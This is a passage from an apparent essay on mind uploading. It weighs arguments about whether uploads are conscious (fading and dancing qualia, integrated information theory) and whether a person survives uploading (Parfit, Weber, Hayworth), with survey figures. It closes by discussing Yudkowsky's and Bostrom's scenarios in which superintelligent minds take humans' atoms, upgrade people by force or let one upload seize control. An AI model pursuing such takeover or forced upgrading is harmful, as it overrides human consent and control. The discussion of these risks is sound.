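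He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He may well be right, but that confidence would rest on the same behaviour, which doesn't show whether someone is conscious. Philosophers have therefore turned to thought experiments about the stages between a biological brain and an artificial one.

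### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the ache of a headache, "qualia". Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, set out to show that a system's qualia depend only on its functional organisation. By this he meant its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states affect each other and the system's behaviour. His claim is a version of functionalism, though he leaves open whether experience is anything more than function. Applied to Ruth, the fading-qualia argument goes like this:

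1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Ruth's brain has exactly the same functional organisation but no experiences.
2. A series of intermediate brains connects Ruth to the duplicate, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. All of them behave as Ruth would.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either stop suddenly or fade away.
4. If it stops suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules in it, wipes out a rich field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
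5. If it fades, some brain in the middle sees a faint pink where Ruth sees bright red. It still says and believes that it sees bright red. It is rational, attentive and in working order, yet it is wrong about nearly everything it feels.
6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the duplicate probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. He concedes that an opponent can accept that consciousness suddenly disappears or fades, but he finds both outcomes highly implausible.

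The philosopher John Searle had already imagined a patient who realises with horror that she is going blind as chips replace her neurons. She wants to cry out that she can't see, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object in front of her. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could account for the horror. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, when they would have supported thoughts about a red object, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are horrified. I find this reply convincing against Searle's story, but only if the chips are perfect. A patient with imperfect chips could easily be both horrified and unable to say so.

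A better objection is that people sometimes make enormous mistakes about their experience. Some patients whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas nothing is wrong with the brain in the middle of his series. But he infers this from the fact that the brain functions as Ruth's does. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove, because if experience depends on more than function, a brain that misreports its experiences has something wrong with it, however normally it functions.

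The argument also has a problem with its intended audience. People who distrust the finished duplicate when it says "I see bright red" do so because it is made of chips, so they have little reason to trust a brain that is half chips and may not find its errors surprising.

### Where a brain stops being a brain

Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers people who tie consciousness to biology a way to deny that it would either vanish suddenly or fade as surgeons replace a patient's neurons. If experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H₂O, then whether the patient has experiences depends on whether she still has a brain. Nobody can say exactly how many neurons surgeons may replace before the organ stops being a brain, just as nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Halfway through the replacement, there is therefore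 no definite answer as to whether she has experiences. But if she has any, they are as vivid as those of someone with an intact brain, so she never sees pink and calls it red.

Mogensen compares this to writing "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again with a lighter and lighter pencil. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence is illegible.

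If surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision before any others, then on a biological view the patient should lose her visual experience and keep the rest. She would still claim to see, so she would be badly wrong about her own experience, and Chalmers's argument would work again. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that experience belongs to the brain's overall pattern of activity and that parts of the pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole, so the patient can't lose only her visual experience. He considers the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also deny that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, though it is hard to see how evolution could have avoided them on the way from single cells to people.

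Mogensen concludes only that we should be less confident that minds made of very different materials can be conscious, which seems about right. He shows that someone can hold a biological view consistently, but he gives others little reason to adopt it. The usual examples don't give them much reason either. Searle pointed out that water pipes could have the same organisation as a brain, and it seems absurd that they would feel anything. Chalmers accepts that they would, and replies that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion neurons to feel anything, yet they do. People also say that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. Neither example shows whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

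### Dancing qualia

Fading qualia might show that the duplicate feels *something*, but it could still see blue where Ruth sees red. Chalmers's other argument is about that possibility:

1. Suppose that the duplicate has exactly Ruth's functional organisation but sees blue where she sees red.
2. Take the brains in the series with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of their neurons replaced. Red and blue are so different that at least two neighbours on this list must have noticeably different experiences.
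3. Build a silicon copy of the circuit by which those neighbours differ, install it beside the original circuit, and add a switch that puts one or the other in control.
4. When someone flips the switch, the patient's experience changes, perhaps from red to blue, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colours dance.
5. The two circuits do the same job, so the patient's thoughts and words go on as before. She is looking straight at an apple as it turns from red to blue, and she doesn't notice.
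6. This is even harder to believe than fading qualia, so functional duplicates probably have the same experiences.

Moravec had described nearly the same switch in 1988. His surgeon gives the patient a button that connects the simulation in place of a small piece of living tissue. She can press and release it to satisfy herself that nothing feels different. By Chalmers's reasoning, this would tell her nothing new. He wrote that there was no point in performing the experiment, because we already know that the subject will report no change.

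Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, accuse the argument of equivocation. It could, for example, confuse a change in experience with an experience of change. To notice that an apple has turned blue, the patient must compare what she sees now with what she remembers. If the new circuit also makes her remember the apple as blue, she has no difference to notice. Her failure to notice would still be strange, but it would be less like overlooking a flashing light. In 1995 Chalmers considered the argument the stronger of his two, but according to Mogensen he has since changed his mind.

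Chalmers also admits that the switch works only if both circuits run at the same speed, so his argument doesn't rule out that running a mind much faster changes its qualia. This gap matters more for uploads than for his original purpose. He calls it arbitrary to think that speed would matter when nothing else does. I agree, but no one has experienced anything close to a million-fold speedup.

A more serious limit is that both arguments apply only to exact functional duplicates. If silicon can't do everything a neuron does, Chalmers's principle may still be true, but it wouldn't apply to the uploads people actually build. An upload with a 0.1% failure rate has a slightly different organisation from Ruth's. Such a small difference seems unlikely to abolish experience, but it might change it, and the tests of fidelity would have to show how large the difference was.

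### A theory on which the wiring of the computer matters

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts act on each other, not on the function they perform together. It gives every physical system a number, Φ, for how much information the system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates this with three small systems that count coins in the same way but have different architectures. The theory assigns them different causal structures and therefore different experiences, or none. A system whose signals travel in only one direction has no experience according to the theory, however cleverly it behaves.

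In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch concluded that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain, as uploading would require. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that the choice of program doesn't affect Φ, because Φ is a property of the machine that runs it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure.

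If the theory is right, how engineers build Ruth's replacement matters a great deal. Artificial neurons in place of her own that physically signalled to each other in the same pattern might preserve much of the structure that Φ measures. An ordinary computer outside her skull would be more practical, but it would not preserve that structure.

The theory's defenders have to accept something like the outcome that Chalmers finds incredible. As the computer took over more of Ruth's brain, her experience would shrink or vanish while she went on insisting that nothing had changed. They can reply that a well-supported theory should overrule our intuitions about introspection. But the theory is controversial, and what it implies about computers is not easy to check. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers publicly asked for an explanation of why, according to the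 theory, computers of the standard design could not be conscious. Other sceptics don't rely on Φ. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) cites an earlier argument that no computational model could simulate a whole brain. That argument casts doubt on whether functional duplicates are possible, which experiments on small animals may eventually settle.

### The chip test

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes an experiment to answer this question. Surgeons replace a small part of a volunteer's brain, in an area that contributes to conscious experience, with a chip and ask the volunteer whether anything is missing. If she says she can no longer see the left half of the room, for example, the chip has failed and engineers can try a different design. If she notices no loss, Schneider would count that as evidence that this kind of chip can support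 consciousness.

The test has an advantage over questioning a finished upload, because most of the volunteer's brain is still biological and she has a lifetime of ordinary experience to compare with. But the chip affects the rest of her brain only through the signals it sends. If those signals match those the original tissue would have sent, she will say that she sees the whole room, whether or not the chip contributes to any experience. Restoring the tissue and asking her again won't help, because her memories of the period will also be normal.

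If she instead reports a loss, some signal must have been different, so the chip was not a functional duplicate. The cause might be an ordinary engineering mistake, so her report would not show that silicon can't support experience. Neither result therefore helps decide between Chalmers's view and the view that only biological tissue can be conscious.

The test would still be worth running as a check on fidelity. Ruth could notice a subtle loss that external measurements had missed, such as a violin no longer sounding quite like hers. If volunteers kept reporting losses even though the chips reproduced every signal known to neuroscientists, the most likely explanation would be that neurons influence each other in some way nobody had thought to copy.

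## Whether the person survives

Even if Ruth's upload passes every test and has experiences just like hers, it might still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same memories and kinds of experience. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. Ruth's family might be content with someone exactly like her, but Ruth has to decide whether to let a machine take her brain apart, and she wants to know whether she will wake up. Wang (2026) says that most of the debate about uploading is about this question, and thinks it depends on the more basic question of whether the upload is conscious.

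### Five accounts of what has to continue

People who want to be uploaded often believe in pattern identity. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) defined a person as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and called everything else "mere jelly". He compared a person to a sentence, which is still one sentence however many books print it, and which lasts until every copy is gone and nobody can remember it. Unlike sentences, people keep changing. If a machine duplicates a person called Ruth and someone immediately destroys one of the two Ruths, Moravec thinks nobody has died, because everything Ruth might have done is still possible. But if both live for a year, he thinks they have become two people, and destroying either is murder.

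It isn't clear which pattern he meant. He also counted it as a transfer if a portable computer watched its owner for years, learned to imitate her, and took over her life when she died. Such a machine might fool Ruth's friends on the phone without reproducing anything that happens inside her head. Someone who believes in pattern identity still has to say how much of a person's inner workings belong to the pattern.

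Theories of psychological continuity require a chain of memories, intentions and character traits in which each stage causes the next. The first and last stages need not have anything in common. At eighty, Ruth may remember nothing from when she was ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. Since one person can't be two people, many of these theories add a rule for cases where the chain splits. According to the "closest continuer" rule, Ruth is whichever later being is most closely related to her.

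On the animal view, Ruth is a human organism and survives as long as that organism stays alive, whatever happens to her mind. Others think she survives only if the physical system that supports her mind keeps going without a break, though its parts may change. Keith Wiley and Michael Cerullo have each defended a branching view, on which a person can split into several people who all continue her equally.

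These views give different answers to the question of whether Ruth survives:

| View | Harmless scan, one upload | Destructive scan, one upload | Replacement over a month | Replacement over a second | Destructive scan, two uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern identity | As both, until they diverge | Yes | Yes | Yes | As both, until they diverge |
| Closest continuer | In her own brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because they tie |
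| Animal identity | In her own body | No | Yes, while her body lives | Yes, while her body lives | No |
| Unbroken physical process | In her own brain | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Branching | As both | Yes | Yes | Yes | As both |

Some of these views have strange consequences. On the closest-continuer view, a technician who starts the program twice instead of once kills Ruth. On the usual version of the animal view, the brain is one organ among many, so Ruth can survive with an artificial brain just as she could with an artificial heart. But on that view she dies when Moravec's surgeon finally disconnects her old body, even though her train of thought continues.

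Replacement over a month is the only procedure after which, on all five views, Ruth survives as an upload, at least while her body lives. That may be why so many people prefer it.

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gives one argument that destructive scanning kills the person and another that it doesn't. At least one must be wrong, and he isn't sure which.

The argument that destructive uploading kills the person begins with a harmless scan. Ruth gets up from the scanner and goes home, while an upload of her starts running in a computer. It seems natural to say that the woman who went home is Ruth and the upload is a copy. The upload would have been exactly the same if the scan had destroyed her brain, and it is hard to see how that destruction could turn a copy of Ruth into Ruth.

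Suppose that the scan is harmless, but the clinic destroys Ruth's brain an hour later. She spends the hour in a waiting room, talking to her upload by video. Moravec would tell her that she is about to lose only an hour of memories, and that her fear is "an evolutionary hangover" from a time when people had only one copy. Most people would probably be terrified anyway. An ordinary destructive scan differs from this one mainly in leaving out the hour when she would feel that fear. If the fear is reasonable, the ordinary scan gives her the same reason for it.

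Optimists who accept the closest-continuer rule can reply that destroying the brain does matter, because it removes a better candidate. But then Ruth's survival depends on events that have nothing to do with the upload. If she dies of a heart attack a week after a harmless scan, an upload that has spent the week as somebody else apparently becomes Ruth, although nothing in it has changed. Optimists can also reply that the upload and the woman with the violin are both Ruth. The two would then have to be the same person, even while one is asleep and the other is practising scales.

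Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the scan as a split, with Ruth surviving as both the original and the upload, though this leaves open who owns the violin. If the scan had instead destroyed Ruth's brain and technicians had started two uploads in identical robot bodies, neither would have the better claim to be her. The intuition that the original is the real Ruth and the upload a mere copy may therefore come largely from the original having kept her body.

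The argument for survival begins with gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of Ruth's brain every month for 100 months, using parts that do exactly the same job. Chalmers makes the strongest case by supposing that she stays conscious during each replacement:

1. Replacing a small part does not interrupt her consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If her consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout.
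3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, Ruth survives.

Anyone who denies that a person survives having her brain replaced bit by bit has to say either that one small replacement kills her or that she dies gradually. Both claims are hard to accept, because ordinary brains also lose neurons and replace their matter over the years.

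Chalmers then imagines faster surgery. If Ruth can survive it over years, she can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. In the limit, the surgeons replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading. A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages are essential, because during gradual replacement there is always a mostly unchanged brain to carry Ruth from one stage to the next. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He is inclined to think the same of destructive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

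### A month, a second and a master switch

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently trust one method and reject the other. They address people who accept that a scan could work perfectly but still say it kills the person. To keep the comparison fair, they assume that scanning produces an artificial brain identical, atom for atom, to the one gradual replacement produces, not a program on an ordinary computer. Koene founded the Carboncopies organisation, and Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation.

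Wiley and Koene connect nanotransfer to scanning and copying through an imaginary third method. It resembles nanotransfer, but with a device beside every neuron and a master switch that replaces all the neurons at once. They claim that this differs from scanning and copying only in distance. The centre of each device would still be 10 to 100 micrometres from the centre of its neuron, so every neuron's function would move slightly. They point out that these moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over the whole brain, so a move of a few metres across an operating theatre should hardly matter.

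That sum is not very persuasive. If everyone in London took one step to the left, the steps would add up to thousands of kilometres, but London would not have moved. Their other argument about distance is better. If distance mattered, either there would be an exact cutoff, so that Ruth survived a move of 93 centimetres and died at 94, or survival would fade with distance, so that some working artificial brain would be 30% Ruth and 70% a stranger. Neither is easy to believe when all the resulting brains are identical.

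Wiley and Koene apply the same reasoning to speed. If speed mattered, then at some speed between a month of surgery and the flip of the master switch, Ruth would have to die suddenly or fade into someone else, although the finished brain is the same at any speed. No measurement could detect the change. They conclude that the simpler theory is that speed makes no difference.

Arguments by small steps are risky. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everybody agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas the question here is *whether* gradual replacement differs from copying. This is fair, but it means the small steps can't settle the matter. They show that it is hard to say where the difference would begin. Someone with an independent reason to believe in the difference can accept that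 difficulty, as we do with heaps.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, offers such a reason. If a garage replaces a car's worn parts over many years, the owner still has the same car. If the mechanics threw away every part one night and assembled the same model from new ones, she would have a new car. Weber explains the difference by "immanent causation", in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. If a Michelangelo statue crumbled and someone rebuilt it perfectly from the dust, the result would be a replica, because the statue didn't cause its own later existence. Gradual replacement preserves immanent causation because new parts have time to become working parts of the old object before they help to cause its later states. The master switch doesn't preserve it, because all the parts are new at once.

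Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as an old one after three units of time. Replacing one part per unit keeps 97% of the parts old at any moment, replacing five keeps 85%, and replacing ten keeps 70%. In general, if a part takes a time *τ* to become old and the whole replacement takes *T*, the share of old parts settles at

1 − *τ*/*T*

as long as *τ* is shorter than *T*.

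For Ruth, the outcome depends on *τ*, and Weber doesn't say how long it would be for an artificial neuron. If it is an hour, replacing her brain over a month keeps the share at 99.9%, and replacing it within an hour reduces it to zero. But perhaps a neuron belongs to a brain because of what it does with its neighbours. A device might then become part of Ruth once it had exchanged a few signals with them, in perhaps ten milliseconds, and replacing her brain over one second would keep the share at 99%.

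The shorter figure seems easier to justify because it depends on something the device does, not just on how long it has been there. If it is right, Weber has found a real difference between gradual replacement and the master switch, but patients would have little reason to pay for a month of surgery when a minute would be enough. Wiley and Koene would be right about nearly all speeds, though possibly not the fastest.

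Weber's difference also matters only to people who think survival requires the same mental hardware, and not to those who accept any reliable cause of psychological continuity, including a scanner and a data file. Weber calls the hardware requirement arguably the standard view, but admits that philosophers still dispute it. He also accepts that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether someone has survived, and thinks this seems impossible only because we can't imagine it from the inside.

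Anyone who chooses gradual replacement to preserve continuity will have to keep protecting that continuity afterwards. Moravec described a computer that constantly shuffles its programs between processors, so that an uploaded mind might move to entirely different hardware in a moment. He considered this harmless, but on the hardware view a sudden enough shuffle could kill the person. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, one advocate of gradual uploading argues that sending a mind as a signal means pausing it, which he considers equivalent to temporary brain death. An upload who wanted a new computer might need another gradual transfer.

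That would rule out restoring Ruth from a backup or beaming her to another planet. It would also slow down Bostrom's fast uploads whenever they moved to a better computer. Uploads who didn't worry about continuity would have an advantage over those who did.

### Whether "pattern" is another word for "soul"

In June 2010 the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist who said he would love to be uploaded, told a transhumanist conference at Harvard that uploading would not work. The New Atlantis (2010) summarised his argument, which was about language. People say that a mind is "in" a brain and that a machine could "move" it from one "receptacle" to another. This treats the mind as an object that travels, but if the mind is something the brain does, there is no such object. Hopkins thought that only a religious idea of the soul would make sense of the description.

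The physicist Mark Gubrud, who had made a similar argument in 2003, accused Moravec of relying on the idea of a soul while calling it "pattern", "process" and "essence". He pointed out that information never exists without something physical to carry it. A machine transfers information by measuring one thing and changing another. In his view, Ruth is one body with one continuous life from birth to death, so a machine that takes her brain apart kills her, whatever it builds afterwards.

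Gubrud also had a good answer to Moravec's claim that the patient would feel no difference during the surgery. Ruth wouldn't feel a difference either if a bomb destroyed all her neurons faster than they could send a signal, so feeling no difference isn't evidence that a person has survived.

The argument about language is weaker. It shows that nothing moves from Ruth's head into the computer, but the optimists' view doesn't require anything to. A wave crosses a lake although the water mostly moves up and down, and it doesn't need a soul to do so. Wiley and Koene deny that minds have locations at all. Moravec used the word "dualism" in his title, but he meant that a mind can outlast any particular machine that runs it, as a program can, which involves nothing supernatural.

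But this defence has a drawback. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like a printed book. There could then be many Ruths, just as there can be many copies of a novel. Philosophers call the novel a "type" and each printed book a "token" of it. Wiley and Koene use this comparison to argue that a person can survive uploading, since a novel lasts as long as any copy does. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, whose argument is discussed in Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller*, objects that two people who read *Ulysses* at the same moment may have the same thing in mind without becoming the same person. That is true, but the rest of their minds would still be very different, so it does not show that two complete copies of one mind must be different people.

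Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concludes that uploading loses the token but saves the type, much as a novel survives when one copy of the book is destroyed. This seems a fair description of what Ruth would be buying. Her daughter could talk to someone of exactly the same type as Ruth, but whether that should satisfy Ruth depends on whether she thinks of herself as the type or the token.

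### Stopping a brain for an hour

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth thinks that people die because of such doubts. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) begins with an operation that surgeons have used since the late 1950s. To reach a dangerous aneurysm deep in the brain, they cool the patient to about 10 degrees Celsius and stop the heart for up to an hour. All signalling between neurons stops. They then warm the patient, who wakes up as if from an ordinary anaesthetic.

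Hayworth imagines a man who refuses this operation because he believes that his self is a pattern of ongoing activity and will vanish when the activity stops. His aneurysm then bursts and kills him. Nobody thinks that real patients die on the table and strangers wake up in their place, so the operation is strong evidence that a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity. This counts against the IEET essay, which treats any such pause as a break in the person, but not against Gubrud or Weber, because the patient keeps the same brain and every cell stays in position.

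Hayworth therefore needs another argument to defend scanning. He divides the self into a "POVself", what a person experiences at a given moment, and a "MEMself", the enormous store of memories, skills and habits in the brain's wiring. He thinks the POVself is tiny and much the same in everybody. If Ruth had a stroke while walking alone in the woods and lost her ability to understand speech, she might not notice until somebody spoke to her. He argues that her sense of having her whole life present to her at every moment is an illusion, like our sense that we see clearly to the edges of our vision. In his view, only the MEMself makes her Ruth, and a good enough scan would capture it.

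This convincingly explains what distinguishes Ruth from other people. But two copies of Ruth would have the same MEMself, at least at first, so the MEMself can't explain what distinguishes them from each other. Hayworth responds with a story in which a researcher plans to copy a man called John perfectly and then stick a pin into one of the two Johns. Before the copying, John says he doesn't mind which one it is. Afterwards, when the researcher chooses John A, John A is frightened and John B is relieved. Hayworth concludes that people are irrational about the self, because nothing important separates the two Johns.

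John's answers may be consistent, though. Someone with two lottery tickets doesn't care which one wins, but he will care if he gives one to his brother. After the copying, John A will feel the pin and John B won't, so John A has a reason for fear that John B lacks. Ruth is in John A's position when she sits in the waiting room after her scan. Hayworth can say that evolution has exaggerated her fear, but he hasn't shown that it is a mistake.

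### The people who preserve brains

For some people this is already a practical decision. Biostasis organisations preserve people after legal death, usually by cooling or chemical fixation, in the hope that later technology will revive them. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 people who work or have worked in the field to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did so. One question asked them to imagine emulation, done as well as possible, as a way of reviving themselves, or someone they knew if they didn't want biostasis:

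| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

So 73% at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. The sample is so small that two people changing their minds would move the result by nine percentage points. The respondents had also chosen to work in a field where optimism about revival is common. McKenzie and colleagues cite another survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

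Philosophers are less optimistic. Surveys have asked them about a "teletransporter", a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. In 2009, according to Chalmers, 38% of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% thought she dies. In a newer survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 35% said she survives and 40% said she dies. In the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view of identity chose survival, compared with only 12% of those who favoured a biological one.

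The practitioners also estimated the chance that each of three methods would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. On average, they gave emulation 62%, molecular nanotechnology 53%, and a simpler kind of cell repair 23%. Nanotechnology could give Ruth back a biological brain, but that might not avoid the problem of identity. In the version that McKenzie and colleagues describe, machines take the brain apart, then either rebuild it from new atoms or store the original atoms and put them back. Keeping the originals would be slower and more expensive. If Weber is right about Michelangelo's statue, it would also be pointless, because a brain rebuilt from its own atoms is still a replica.

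Uploading people is unlikely to settle whether they survive it. Hayworth predicts that by 2110, after a few successful procedures, nobody will seriously ask whether an upload is the same person. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading happens, most people will become convinced that people survive it. But one practitioner observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was. Enthusiasts will volunteer first, so nearly all the early uploads will report that they survived, but these reports are no better evidence of survival than of consciousness.

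### Whether identity is what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers, thought that everyone was asking about the wrong thing. His argument uses an operation in which surgeons separate the two halves of a brain. People can live with only one half, and doctors already remove the other in some cases of severe epilepsy. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes like this:

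1. If surgeons moved one half of Ruth's brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, she would survive.
2. If they moved each half into its own body, there would be two people, each related to Ruth just as the single survivor was.
3. She can't be identical to both, because they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. So she is identical to neither.
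4. But nothing is missing from her relation to either of them. A double success can't be as bad as death.
5. What matters must therefore be the relation, not identity.

Parfit called this "relation R". It consists of psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, and the overlapping chains they form. Chalmers extends the idea to uploading. After a harmless scan, Ruth may not be identical to the upload that talks to her in the waiting room, but if she has relation R to it, she has what matters in survival. The same would be true of each of two uploads made by a destructive scan.

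This comes close to the branching view. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends branching even when the original person stays awake during the scan, and denies that her stream of consciousness must continue only in her old body. On both views, a split would not count as Ruth's death. They disagree mainly about whether to call the result identity, which would require either giving up the rule that one person can't become two or finding a way around it. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that two people had shared the body all along, and that the split only separated them. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* rejects Lewis's suggestion and again treats the person as a type that can have several tokens.

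The choice between such views has practical consequences for copies, as in Den Otter's plan to delete his test copies. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of branching regard every branch as a separate person from the start, so deleting one is killing. Others, including Hayworth, think that identity lies mainly in memories, which might make deletion acceptable in some cases if the memories survive elsewhere. By Parfit's reasoning, a copy deleted after a minute loses very little, because another being has nearly all of its memories and plans, though the copy might disagree.

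Parfit's opponents can say that relation R leaves out what people worry about most. Ruth wants to know whether she will feel anything after the scan, and the reply "you will be strongly connected to someone who does" sounds evasive. In the 2009 survey, 12% of philosophers favoured the view that identity is a further fact, beyond any physical or psychological connection. On that view, Ruth's question has an answer that no scan or interview could reveal. On Parfit's view, she knows everything there is to know once she knows which of her memories and traits will continue and what will cause them to.

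### Outgrowing oneself

Uploading may threaten Ruth's survival less than enhancing her mind afterwards. Chalmers thinks an upload can survive even a complete change of mental architecture, as long as the change happens one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. This naturally extends his argument about gradual replacement, but enhancement is meant to alter Ruth's mind, while perfect replacement leaves it as it was.

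Small losses compound over repeated upgrades, as they would over a thousand sessions of surgery. If each upgrade preserves 95% of the memories and traits Ruth had just before it, only about half of the original Ruth remains after 14 upgrades and 1% after 90. If she upgrades once in each year of her own experience, she will reach 1% in about 33 days when running a thousand times faster than a brain, or in 47 minutes at a million times the speed. Each stage is strongly connected to the last, so theories of psychological continuity imply that she has survived. But Parfit's relation R also includes direct connections, which come in degrees, so he could say that hardly anything that mattered to her is left.

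*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes a way for people to be upgraded without losing their original selves. The scenario, called "The Archive", is the fourth reason it lists why superintelligent minds might leave some room for human ones. Yudkowsky supposed that beyond a certain level of intelligence, "nothing remains of the old personality." But if computing power and memory are unlimited, a person's old selves can be kept as running programs, from her present self up to the most intelligent version that is still recognisably her. Millions of other versions might change themselves beyond recognition, but the original would always exist as a backup. He gave the scenario a low probability, though he thought it was probably the most enjoyable one for humans.

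He was much more confident that human desires would not survive becoming superintelligent. He compared people who expect their superintelligent selves to keep their present goals to people who expect still to enjoy chocolate, and called this wishful thinking. In his view, evolution gave humans an arbitrary and inconsistent set of goals, and a mind that could redesign itself would replace them with rational ones. This assumes that reasoning can show a desire to be wrong, as it can a belief. A superintelligent Ruth might understand why evolution made her enjoy music and still see no reason to stop. She could then protect that enjoyment through every upgrade, so she would lose her personality only if she chose to.

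The Archive also doesn't give Ruth quite what she wanted. The archived Ruth is safe but no more intelligent than before. If nothing of Ruth remains in the superintelligent mind, its achievements aren't hers in any sense she would care about. Only the versions in between are both enhanced and still Ruth, and they can't be enhanced further without ceasing to be her. Yudkowsky thought the archived selves would enjoy having "gods to talk to", though Moravec had wanted uploading to spare him that kind of conversation. Ruth might reasonably prefer such conversations to disappearing, if she had the choice. But Yudkowsky said he had no idea whether superintelligent minds would value humans at all, or whether those that did would upgrade them by force.

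## Takeover, forced uploading and the gradual loss of human minds

In 1998 Yudkowsky reduced the fate of humanity after a singularity to three questions about superintelligent minds. Do they need our atoms, or do they already have all the power they want? Do they consider humans valuable? If they do, would they upgrade us by force? He then worked out what would happen to people in each case:

| Need our atoms? | Value humans? | Upgrade by force? | What happens to people |
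|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Either | They all become superintelligent or all stay human for ever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent |
| No | Yes | No | They live in a virtual world until they "grow up" |
| No | No | Either | The superintelligent minds leave them alone, or let them have all the computing power they want |

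Valuing humans is not enough, because in three of the four combinations where the superintelligent minds value people, they don't ask people what they want. Yudkowsky added that if such minds needed our atoms, they might keep only the "valuable" part of each person.

He later rejected much of this outlook. In his 2008 autobiographical essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he called it a mistake to have believed that superintelligent minds would settle on rational goals. He has since argued that a superintelligent AI would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, including pointless ones. If so, whether such a mind values humans depends on its origin, which for an upload is the person whose brain was scanned.

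Yudkowsky's questions also leave out whether anyone would feel anything afterwards. A fuller comparison needs to cover whether people live on, whether they consent, and whether anybody experiences anything of value. Bostrom (2002) sorted disasters differently in *Existential Risks*, and explained his terms again in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses what we value.

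| Outcome | Do people live on? | Do they consent? | Does anyone experience anything of value? | Bostrom's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent minds use our atoms | No | No | Perhaps those minds do | Bang |
| One upload takes control | If the upload allows it | No | Only what the upload permits | Shriek |
| A permanent ban on becoming posthuman | Yes | Some do | Yes, within human limits | Crunch |
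| Forced uploading or rewriting | Philosophers disagree | No | Probably | None |
| Competition removes human traits | Less and less | To each step | Less and less | Whimper |
| Uploads have no experiences | No | Yes, by mistake | No | None |
| Chosen enhancement | Yes, if they change gradually | Yes | Yes | Not a disaster |

Bostrom judges every outcome against humanity's potential, so he would count a million years of contented human life as a disaster if people could never become anything more. His scheme has no separate category for forced uploading, because people uploaded without their consent might still flourish. Anyone who thinks consent matters for its own sake would have to add it to the scheme.

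### One upload, or a million copies of one

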